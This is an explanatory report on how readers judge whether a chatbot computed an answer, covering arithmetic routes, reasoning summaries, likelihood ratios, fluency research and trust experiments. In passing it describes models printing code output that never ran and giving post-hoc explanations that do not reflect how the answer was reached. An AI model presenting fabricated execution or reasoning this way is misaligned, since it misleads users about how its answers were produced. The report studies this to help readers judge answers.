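# Surface cues people use to judge whether a language model actually computed something

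## What counts as computing an answer, and what the reader can see

A large language model is a program that generates text, including the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can print working, equations, code and program output whether or not any matching computation took place. Most readers see only the screen, so they judge whether it did from surface cues. These are visible features of an answer or its interface that a reader takes as evidence of how the system produced the answer. Suppose someone types "What is 4,827 × 6,593?" and the chatbot replies that the product is 31,824,411. The product is correct, but the reader can't tell from the reply how the chatbot got it.

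A language model processes text as tokens, the units in its vocabulary, which include whole words, pieces of words, punctuation and digits. Of the models that *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) examined, LLaMA 3 and OLMo 2 have tokens for multi-digit strings such as 147, while Gemma 2 splits numbers into single digits. The model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model therefore produces 31,824,411 from left to right, with the leading 3 before the final 1, whereas a person multiplying on paper finds the final 1 first.

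A network may multiply internally before it produces each token, even though the loop contains no multiplication step. The loop determines only how the output appears. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) argues that the need to predict the next token accurately can organise a network's activity into a structure that works like a computation procedure. The closest analogy it offers is mental arithmetic, where the result of a simple operation can come to mind without any conscious steps.

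### Four routes to 31,824,411

The model may be recalling the product from its training text, much as people know 12 × 12 without working it out. Recall is a good explanation for small or often quoted products. It is unlikely here, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers and ordinary text contains few of their products.

The network can also calculate the product internally, before it generates the first digit. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had models answer four-digit multiplication problems immediately, with no written steps. GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right and Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3%, against 65.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33.2% for GPT-5.2. Memory can't easily explain the top scores, though they depend on the set-up, since the same Qwen model scored 90.6% when the researchers ran it locally. In *Why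 Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internal workings of a model that had learned to multiply without written steps and found that it stores partial products and retrieves them later.

A model can multiply by writing out the steps taught in school. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) breaks multiplication into small tasks for a model to learn: multiply two digits, add the carry, extract a digit, and attach a digit on the left. To calculate 4,827 × 6,593, the model starts with 4,827 × 3: 3 × 7 = 21, write 1 and carry 2; 3 × 2 + 2 = 8; 3 × 8 = 24, write 4 and carry 2; 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. The first row is therefore 14,481. The other rows are 434,430 (for the 90), 2,413,500 (for the 500) and 28,962,000 (for the 6,000), and the four add up to 31,824,411. Each row becomes part of the text the model uses to predict what follows,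 so the network does not have to hold every partial product internally.

*Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, gives a small demonstration of how prompting can help. A model got one of three products right with no guidance in the prompt, and all three when the prompt set out the necessary skills and worked through an example. Its unguided replies ended in much the same way whether they were right or wrong. One ended with "299 × 89 = 26911", which is 300 too high, and another with "952 × 76 = 72352", which is correct.

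Reasoning models generate steps like these, called the reasoning text or chain of thought, before the final answer. In late 2025, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* found that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, while models that did little or no written reasoning multiplied very poorly. GPT-5.5's score shows that four-digit products no longer require written reasoning.

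Finally, a program outside the model can do the multiplication. The model generates a tool call, a structured request for outside software to run something, here perhaps the line `4827 * 6593`. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then generates its reply. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model calls a weather tool, receives a result of 20°C and sunny, and repeats it in a closing sentence. The model still generates that sentence token by token, so the digits the reader sees may differ from the harness's result even when that result is correct. Anthropic also warns that Claude Opus 5, with thinking off, can occasionally emit a tool call as plain text, in which case a harness that looks for the structured form would run nothing.

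All four routes can produce the same sentence, and a longer reply doesn't show which one was used. A model that recalled the number, or calculated it internally, can then generate the four rows of long multiplication. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses the term "post-hoc explanation" for text that a model generates after the answer to justify it. A system that ran a program can print the same rows even though no part of it multiplied that way. A model with no tools can generate a line of Python with 31824411 underneath, as if the code had run.

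A chat window's appearance reveals little about whether the assistant can run code. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* that tools with similar interfaces can differ widely in this ability. The assistant whose logs they studied ran on OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 and could not execute code. OpenAI released a Python interpreter for GPT-4 in 2023, at first only for paying subscribers who opted in, so some people using a similar interface during the same period did have a system that could run code.

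### Right, computed, and computed as shown

A reader who asks whether a chatbot "really worked it out" may be asking whether the answer is right, whether the system computed it, or whether the system computed it in the way shown. In this report, a system computes an answer when it uses a procedure that would also work on inputs absent from its training text. Retrieving a stored product does not meet this definition, while internal calculation, written steps and a program all can. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since long multiplication itself relies on memorised single-digit tables, but it is usable for a product of this size.

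A model can give the right answer without computing it, for example by reproducing 12 × 12 = 144 from its training text. Computed answers can also be wrong. If the model swaps two digits in its tool call and requests `4827 * 6539`, the harness will correctly return 31,563,753, but that isn't the product the user asked for.

A model can compute an answer without using the steps it shows. It may work out 31,824,411 internally and then print long multiplication as though the rows had produced it, and every row may still be correct. Reasoning text that comes before the answer may also differ from how the model reached it. Anthropic, writing about its decision to make Claude's thinking visible, said it did not know for certain that the displayed thought process represents what happens in the model.

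Whether an answer is right is also separate from whether it was computed as shown. Suppose the written steps contain a carrying error that gives 4,827 × 3 as 14,471, and the model adds the rows as written to get 31,824,401. The model computed that answer as shown, but the answer is wrong. If the same faulty row appears above the correct total, the answer is right, but the printed rows do not add up to it, so something other than the displayed addition supplied the correct digit.

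### What current products display

As of December 2026, a chatbot user sees an answer, sometimes a summary of the reasoning text, and sometimes a panel showing tool use. The leading companies hide the reasoning text itself.

Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* says that the Claude apps show a "Thinking" indicator with a timer and an expandable summary above the response. Users cannot turn thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent models. The help page suggests that reviewing the summary can be valuable for verifying how Claude reached its conclusion. This seems to overstate the summary's usefulness, because the developer documentation states that a different model produces it and that no setting returns the original text. Developers who build on the recent models get the summary only if they request it. One sample response in the documentation has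 an empty thinking field and the sentence "The answer is 12,231."

OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning from developers and offers summaries on request. In a sample from its documentation, the question is the capital of France. The summary describes the question as straightforward, calls the answer a well-known fact and plans a brief reply, so a display of reasoning can accompany an answer the model almost certainly recalled. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, developers receive only the final output from Gemini models by default, and the optional summaries may be empty for simple requests. Some models do expose their full reasoning text, and Palod and colleagues showed people text from one of them, DeepSeek R1.

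Since 7 October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings afterwards, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The same update allows replies to include interactive elements such as calculators. A calculator in the conversation works on whatever the user enters, so it doesn't show where a number in the text beside it came from. The amount of reasoning also varies with the user's settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists both an Instant and a Thinking option for GPT-6.2.

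Tool panels are the closest thing users see to a record of execution. For some data-analysis tasks, ChatGPT writes Python and runs it in a notebook environment, and OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* tells users to review the code, outputs and assumptions before relying on the result. Coursera describes a "View analysis" button at the end of a reply that opens the code ChatGPT wrote and executed. Since 16 October, GPT-6 Pro users on the Pro plan can also open completed tasks to see what each of several agents did. The Python that accompanies a run in such a panel can also appear in an ordinary code block within a reply, where it may not have been run.

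### Diagnostic value

Some of these cues deserve more weight than others. A cue's diagnostic value is how much it should change a reader's belief, and the likelihood ratio measures it:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{computed})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{not computed})}$$

A cue's likelihood ratio is the share of computed answers that carry it divided by the share of all other answers that carry it. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees the cue multiplies their prior odds that the answer was computed by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so such a cue is no help in judging whether the answer was computed.

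"Computed" here means specifically that outside software ran a program to get the answer. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the reader starts by assuming a 50% chance that the answer was computed, or odds of 1 to 1. The two cues are a code block in the reply and a tool-call record, in which the harness, not the model, logs what it ran and what came back.

| Cue (invented figures) | Present when a program ran | Present when none ran | Likelihood ratio | Belief if present | Belief if absent |
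|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code block in the reply | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |
| Tool-call record | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99% | 5% |

Suppose a program produced 100 of 200 answers. If code blocks appear in 90 of those 100 and in 80 of the others, then a program produced 90 of the 170 answers with code blocks, or about 53%. If tool-call records appear in 95 of the 100 and in 1 of the others, then a program produced 95 of the 96 answers with tool-call records, or about 99%.

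The two cues are almost equally common when a program did run. They differ in how often each appears when no program ran, and readers are least likely to know that rate because an unexecuted code block does not look like a failure. In this example, a missing code block is more informative than a present one. Its absence lowers the reader's belief that a program ran from 50% to 33%, while its presence raises that belief only to 53%.

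The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who began at 10%, perhaps because the chatbot rarely uses tools for arithmetic, would end at about 11% after seeing the code block and 91% after seeing the record.

A reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of two cues only if the presence of one does not make the other more likely, among computed answers and among uncomputed ones considered separately. A code block, a line of output beneath it and the sentence "I ran this" often fail this condition because a model can generate all three together. Treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

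A likelihood ratio also applies to only one question at a time. The tool call with the swapped digits would leave a flawless record of execution, which would be nearly decisive evidence that a program ran, but the answer would still be wrong by more than a quarter of a million.

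## Why text that reads easily seems true

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists were studying how much surface cues change people's beliefs, as distinct from how much they should. One of their main findings is that people are somewhat more likely to judge a claim true when it is easy to read or take in, even if the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the letters. They call this ease "processing fluency".

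Ease of reading is only one of the things people use to judge whether a claim is true. In *Judging Truth*, Brashier and Marsh (2020) write that people infer truth from base rates, feelings and consistency with what they remember. Most of what people hear is true, so the base rate favours believing a claim. Fluency is one of the feelings, and people tend to rely on feelings when memory can't tell them whether a claim is true, as it won't for a multiplication result like 31,824,411.

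Most of this research measures whether people believe a statement, not whether they think anyone worked it out. Applying it to computed answers requires assuming that readers who find a reply easy to read and believe it will also think the system used a competent procedure to produce it.

### From ease to belief

Suppose someone asks a chatbot what €5,000 will grow to in eight years at 3.5% interest, compounded yearly. The chatbot replies in two short sentences, with the correct amount, €6,584.05, in bold. In *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013) describe three steps by which the ease of reading such a reply could affect what the reader thinks of it.

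The reader first has to feel that the reply is easy to read. Familiar words and clear type make reading easier, and the reader senses this without observing the mental processes behind it. Unkelbach and Greifeneder compare this to hunger, which people feel without direct access to their blood glucose level. Next, the reader has to attribute the ease to the reply. If they attribute it to their new glasses instead, it doesn't affect their judgment of the interest calculation. Finally, they have to decide what the ease means, using either their own theories of what makes thinking easy or what they have learned from past feedback.

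The same feeling of ease can support different conclusions, depending on what the reader is trying to judge. A reader deciding whether a reply is true may take ease as a sign of truth, while one trying to remember whether they have seen the reply before may take ease as a sign that they have. In experiments that Corneille and colleagues published in 2020, participants asked whether statements had circulated as fake news on social media said yes more often to statements they had already seen. Without that framing, repetition made statements seem true, as it usually does.

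Unkelbach and Greifeneder borrow a distinction from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model" between how closely a cue tracks what it is supposed to indicate and how much weight people give it. School grades, for instance, track intelligence imperfectly, and some institutions weigh them heavily while others ignore them. How closely a cue tracks its target plays much the same role as diagnostic value. The weight depends on the reader, and readers are biased when the weight they give a cue is out of proportion to how closely it tracks its target.

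Ease of reading can be a reasonable cue to truth. People mostly pass on what they believe, and a fact has one true version but many possible false ones, so any given true statement is likely to be repeated more often than any given false one. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so ease has some connection with truth when it comes from repetition, but not when it comes from legible type.

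A new claim can also feel familiar because of its wording. Zhang and Schwarz reported in 2020 that people were more likely to believe claims whose phrases often occur together in ordinary language. This seems especially relevant to language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations and so should tend to produce common word combinations whether or not the claim is right.

### The legibility experiment

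The best-known test of reading ease alone varied how statements looked but not what they said. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements that each placed a city in a country, such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half the statements named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in either highly visible colours (blue and red) or moderately visible ones (green, yellow and light blue).

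Participants judged the moderately visible statements true at chance level and the highly visible ones true significantly more often than chance. The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports it as d = 0.13, meaning that the two averages were 0.13 standard deviations apart. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a random score from the higher set would beat one from the lower set about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. For repetition, a meta-analysis of 70 studies found d = 0.49, which corresponds to about 64%.

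Other results on legibility vary widely. According to Silva and colleagues, Parks and Toth (2006) found no significant main effect of legibility, only an interaction with d = 0.12, while Hansen and colleagues (2008) found d = 0.51. Unkelbach (2007) reported effects between 1.09 and 1.65, but the experiment first used feedback to train participants to associate colour contrast with truth or falsehood, so it is a poor guide to how untrained readers behave. A small effect of legibility seems plausible, but its size is uncertain.

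Researchers disagree about whether all kinds of ease affect judgement in the same way. Alter and Oppenheimer's review *Uniting the Tribes of Fluency to Form a Metacognitive Nation* (2009) argues that they do, whether the ease comes from a font, a rhyme or a memory. Silva and colleagues tested this by teaching participants to associate ease with falsehood. During training, every false statement appeared in high-contrast colours for one group and was a repeated statement for the other. The association was harder to teach with repetition than with colour. In a second experiment, what participants had learned from colour did not carry over to repeated statements, although Unkelbach had earlier found that it did. The ease of a chatbot's prose comes mainly from its wording and organisation, so neither the colour results nor the repetition results apply to it directly.

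### When the effect weakens

Ease of reading has to stand out to have much influence on whether text seems true. In a 2009 study by Dechêne and colleagues, described by Unkelbach and Greifeneder, participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones when a list mixed the two, but not when lists were all new or all repeated. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, conclude from research in several domains that a change in ease, or a departure from what people expect, matters more than the absolute level. If that holds for chatbots, smooth prose should make a reply more believable mostly when the reader has just come from a badly written forum thread, and less so during a long conversation where every reply is equally smooth.

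Knowing where the ease or difficulty comes from also weakens its influence. Novemsky and colleagues found in 2007 that a hard-to-read font stopped affecting people's choices once they realised the font was causing the difficulty. Warnings are less effective. Jalbert and colleagues found that telling participants beforehand that some statements would be false reduced the effect of repetition but did not eliminate it. Warning them afterwards made no detectable difference.

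*Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition raised belief even in claims participants knew enough to reject. For example, repeating that the Atlantic is the largest ocean makes people more likely to believe it, even if they know the Pacific is larger. Using that knowledge early seems to help. In experiments by Brashier, when young adults judged a claim's truth on first seeing it, they later drew on what they knew, and repetition no longer raised their belief. A reader who estimates the savings balance before reading the chatbot's figure may benefit similarly, though these experiments did not test calculations.

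People's accounts of catching chatbot errors are consistent with this. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, 187 of whom used language models. About two thirds of the users had noticed a hallucination, a false but plausible output, and another 14% weren't sure whether they had. More than half of those who had noticed one said they recognized it by poor content, such as inconsistent or plainly wrong answers. The survey could count only the errors people noticed, and someone without a rough idea of the answer can easily miss a wrong balance in a well-written reply.

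A related claim, that hard-to-read text makes people think harder, has weak support. Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that hard-to-read type improved scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency*, found that people spent longer on hard-to-read problems but did not change their answers. Legibility had no effect on their confidence or accuracy. In two further experiments, accuracy on the test rose, but only among participants of high cognitive ability. Meyer and colleagues pooled 16 experiments in 2015 and found no evidence that the font affected scores. These results concern careful reasoning and do not undermine the link between ease of reading and perceived truth, but they give little reason to expect that making a chatbot's text harder to read would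 make its users more careful.

### What readers notice on the screen

Fluency research mostly presents statements one at a time. A web page or chat window presents many features at once, and a reader may overlook most of them. Fogg (2003), in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, drew on four years of research on websites with more than 6,500 participants to propose that a feature affects credibility only if the user notices it and then makes a judgement about it:

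$$\text{prominence} \times \text{interpretation} = \text{credibility impact}$$

Prominence is the likelihood that a user notices a feature, and interpretation is the value, good or bad, that the user assigns to it. The two multiply, so even a damning feature has no effect if nobody notices it. Prominence depends on the user's motivation, task and experience, among other things, and interpretation depends on the user's assumptions, knowledge and circumstances.

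The theory reconciles two results from 2002 that had seemed to conflict. When researchers asked people by telephone how a privacy policy would affect a site's credibility, it appeared to be a key factor. But people evaluating live websites almost never noticed the policy, and it had virtually no effect. Live users did mention appearance. Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, had 2,684 people compare pairs of sites and found that 46.1% of their comments referred to the "design look", more than to any other feature.

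The bold €6,584.05 in the reply about savings is hard to miss. One reader may take it as a sign of an exact calculation, while an accountant may ignore it, knowing that any program can print a number in bold. If the chat window also has a small notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, people might well say in a survey that it would make them cautious, but if few users look at it, it will have as little effect as the privacy policies did. A spelling mistake in the reply would probably matter more to someone about to move their savings than to someone who is merely curious. In a 1999 experiment, typing errors on web pages likewise did more damage to credibility the more critical the user's need for information.

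The theory is better at organising results than at predicting them. If a cue has no effect, users may have overlooked it or interpreted it neutrally, and the theory is compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires separate measurements, such as tracking what people look at and then asking how they interpreted it.

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) describes four features of a technology that can supply cues about whether its content is credible. These cues trigger heuristics, or rules of thumb. The features that give the model its name are modality (the form of the message, such as text or speech), agency (who or what appears to be its source), interactivity (how far the user can act on the system and get a response) and navigability (how the user moves through the material).

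Agency may be the most important of these for the savings reply. The source appears to be a computer, which can trigger what Sundar calls the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are accurate and free of bias. That belief is sound for a pocket calculator, but a chatbot may have generated the figure without using a calculator. Interactivity also plays a part, since the system seems responsive and capable when the user asks about 4% interest and gets a new figure at once. A link to a bank's website is a navigability cue that may make the figure seem supported, even to a user who never opens the link. The same figure might make a different impression in another modality, such as a chart or a spoken reply.

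Both accounts allow the interface to change how credible a text seems, but an early test with ChatGPT found almost no such change. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023), in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, showed 606 people images of four short encyclopedia-style texts in July 2023. Each person saw the texts all in a ChatGPT window, all on a Wikipedia page or all as plain text. In every interface, two texts came from Wikipedia and two from ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, median trustworthiness was 4.25 in all three interfaces, and median competence ranged from 4.25 to 4.33.

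The same experiment does not fit well with the simple idea that text seems more credible when it is easier to read. Participants found the ChatGPT texts clearer than the human ones and spent about 5% less time per word on them, yet they rated the two kinds equally competent and trustworthy. One possible reason is that the ratings were already high, leaving little room to rise. The texts covered uncontroversial topics such as Canada and the Academy Awards, and the researchers had found no major errors in the ChatGPT versions, so the study could not test whether smooth prose makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Each participant also saw only one interface, so no contrast with another drew attention to it. The result is still useful as a historical record, since 29% of the participants had never used a language model or did not know of any.

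### Reasons with nothing in them

People can also accept a reply because it is phrased as an explanation. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush), and others what Langer and colleagues called "placebic" information, a reason that adds nothing (needing to make copies).

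When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when given the real reason and 93% when given the empty one. With twenty pages, 42% agreed when given the real reason but only 24% when given the empty one, the same as with no reason. These people were granting a favour, not evaluating a claim, but the contrast suggests that an empty reason works best when little is at stake.

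Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to algorithmic advice. Thirty people in three groups used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real explanation or a placebic (empty) one. People trusted the prototype about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it supports the possibility of a placebo effect but does not establish that empty explanations work as well as real ones. In the savings example, a placebic explanation would be that the chatbot reached €6,584.05 by analysing the deposit and the interest rate, which could be said of any balance, including a wrong one.

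### What polish used to cost

Readers had good reason to give some weight to polish, because a clear, well-organised report used to take time and skill. A writer who produced one was more likely to have also had the skill and taken the time to get the content right. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes the general principle that a signal separates the able from the less able only if it is harder for the less able to send.

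Good writing becomes weaker evidence of care when careless writers can produce it easily. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of careful reports are well written but only 20% of careless ones are. Good writing then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of care. If language models raise those shares to 95% and 90%, the ratio drops to about 1.06. Readers who learned to trust polish when it was a better sign of care will now give it too much weight. In the savings reply, a model that wrongly used simple interest would get €6,400, and it could present that figure in the same two sentences, with the same bold type.

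Scientific papers offer some evidence of this change. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., *Science*, 2025) analysed preprints from three large repositories and used patterns in the text to identify those probably written with a language model's help. Among preprints without signs of model use, more complex writing went with a better chance of later publication, which the study used as a measure of quality. Among those with such signs, more complex writing went with a lower chance. Journal acceptance is an imperfect measure of quality, and the detection method will have misclassified some papers. Complex writing is also harder to read, so the cue that failed here was apparent effort and command of the language, which differs from the easy prose of a chatbot.

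## Step-by-step working and longer explanations

Readers can check a line of working, unlike a clear font or a smooth sentence. Someone who sees 4,827 × 3 = 14,471 in the working can redo the multiplication, find the mistake and reject the answer. They can also take the mere presence of working as a sign of a proper calculation. Checking the working improves discrimination, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, while merely noticing it makes readers more likely to accept any answer, which increases overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers.

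Only an experiment that includes wrong answers can show whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones or just make them readier to accept any answer. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2024. Most found that explanations made people readier to accept answers, while the evidence that explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones is weak.

### Exam problems that most readers could not solve

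Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation in May 2026. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. An AI had answered four correctly and four wrongly. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, so they had to judge each answer from what was on the screen. They earned $3 plus $0.25 for each correct judgment.

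Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the full reasoning text from DeepSeek R1, the model that had produced the answers. A third saw a summary of that text instead, much like those that chatbots display. The other two groups saw explanations from a different model, DeepSeek V3. One of them got arguments that the answer was correct, whether or not it was, and the other got arguments both for and against.

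One of the problems asked for the value of this integral:

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2 \cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. In its reasoning text, it substituted −x for x, added the result to the original integral so that the 1 + eˣ cancelled, and integrated the rest by parts. It also included remarks such as "But we must be cautious", which a reader could easily take as a sign of care. V3 argued against the answer by listing mistakes that someone could make, such as losing a factor of ½, without identifying an actual error.

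| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), follows from the other two. It is a standard measure of discrimination in psychology:

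$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false acceptances})$$

Hits are right answers that people accepted, and false acceptances are wrong answers that they accepted. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(54%) is 0.10 and z(75%) is 0.67. For reasoning text, d′ is 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept 10% of all answers or 90%, so a general readiness to accept answers does not raise d′. A person who accepted 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones would have a d′ of 1, and all five groups scored well below that.

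Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning text and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for reasoning text do not support this. People who saw it accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who saw only the answer, while acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 percentage points. The claim fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

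Reasoning text made people accept more answers overall, 64.5% compared with 57.3% when they saw the answer alone. If discrimination had stayed at 0.16, this increase would have meant accepting about 67% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. Instead, people accepted 75% and 54%. They probably got some real information from the text, which offset their greater readiness to accept when the answer was wrong.

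The paper's measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, points the same way. It was highest when people saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for reasoning text and 40.9% for arguments on both sides. The researchers attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned people to groups at random, so every group should have had about the same knowledge, and that alone shouldn't make one group's figure higher. Limited knowledge does explain why people who saw only the answer had little to judge it by, which implies that the explanations helped the other groups.

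Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so every d′ in the table has a margin of error of roughly ±0.36. The real margin is probably wider, because each person made eight judgments, which are unlikely to be independent. Even the largest gap, between 0.16 and 0.57, could be due to chance, and the order of the four kinds of explanation could easily change if the experiment were repeated. The study therefore does not establish that reasoning text improves discrimination, but it also gives no good reason to believe that such text only persuades.

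### Working that people found helpful

Another result from the same experiment is more worrying. After each problem, participants who had seen any kind of explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who saw reasoning text said yes 56.5% of the time. When they said yes, they accepted 86.7% of the answers but judged only 55.8% correctly, barely more than the roughly 55% they would have scored by accepting every answer. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones.

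When people said the reasoning text had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% of answers and judged 66.7% correctly.

Finding the text helpful was only slight evidence that the answer was right. People found it helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. A reader who thought an answer was 50% likely to be right should therefore raise that to about 55% after finding the text helpful. But people accepted answers more than twice as often when they found the text helpful as when they did not. This may be partly because they rated the text after judging the answer, and accepting an answer may have made them more inclined to call the reasoning helpful.

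Participants' sense of understanding was an even poorer guide to where the answer came from. They most often said they understood how the model had reached its answer when they saw the one-sided explanation (83.0%), which was written by DeepSeek V3, a model that had no part in producing the answer. The figure was lowest for R1's actual reasoning text, which may or may not reflect R1's internal computation. A tidy justification may be easier to follow than several paragraphs of a model trying things out.

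An earlier study suggests that readers seldom notice a bad explanation unless they can compare it with a better one. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) had 99 people evaluate headlines that a language model had suggested for news articles. Some headlines came with no explanation, some with a genuine attempt at one, and some with a deliberately false one. When people ranked the replies against each other, they trusted those with explanations more, and trusted false explanations less than genuine ones. When they rated each reply by itself, the differences disappeared. Chatbot users also normally see one reply at a time. Because headlines have no single right answer, the study measured trust, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

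### Arguments for and against

In the exam experiment, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest share for any format. They accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw the answer alone. If the improvement is real, it came from people distinguishing right answers from wrong ones better, with no change in their overall willingness to accept answers. Palod and colleagues compare the method to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses. In their table, both this format and the summary of the reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, though the summary did so by smaller amounts. They nevertheless describe the two-sided format as the only one that did both.

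Arguments against an AI's answer seem less useful to people who already know the correct one. Participants who said they knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, but only 61.5% when they also saw arguments for and against it, their lowest accuracy in any format. Among participants who thought they could solve the problem given time, accuracy was 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with both arguments. These subgroups are small, so the percentages are rough.

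*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with common-sense questions, a subject nearly everyone knows well. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for this answer (a bedroom is a private space) and one against it (people in many households share bedrooms). Participants then rated the answer's plausibility from 1 to 5.

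Seeing arguments for both sides made people worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, compared with an earlier study in which people rated answers without any arguments. On one set of questions, ratings of correct answers fell by 0.75 points while ratings of wrong answers rose by only 0.05, so the gap between them narrowed from about 1.8 points to 1.0. On another set, ratings of correct answers fell by 0.65 points and ratings of wrong answers by only 0.17, which narrowed the gap from about 1.9 points to 1.5.

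One-sided arguments also narrowed the gap. They raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and, more surprisingly, lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that hearing someone argue for an obvious answer makes people doubt that it is obvious.

A language model can produce an argument against any answer, so the existence of such an argument is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Its value depends on whether the reader can judge its quality. Having specific points to consider may help people with no other information, but it mostly gives people who were already right a reason to doubt themselves.

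### Length and confidence

The explanations in the exam experiment differed in content as well as length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied length more directly. Its 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some questions were multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics and history, and others were short-answer trivia.

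The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, or a d′ of roughly 0.3. They were also overconfident, giving high probabilities to many wrong answers.

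To test length, the researchers had the models write long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and short ones of 24 to 34 words. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

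The explanations could be bad even when the answers were correct. One question was what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is their velocity, but one short explanation justified it with the false claim that collisions conserve velocity. They conserve momentum, so a reader who accepted this reply ended up with the right answer and a false belief about physics.

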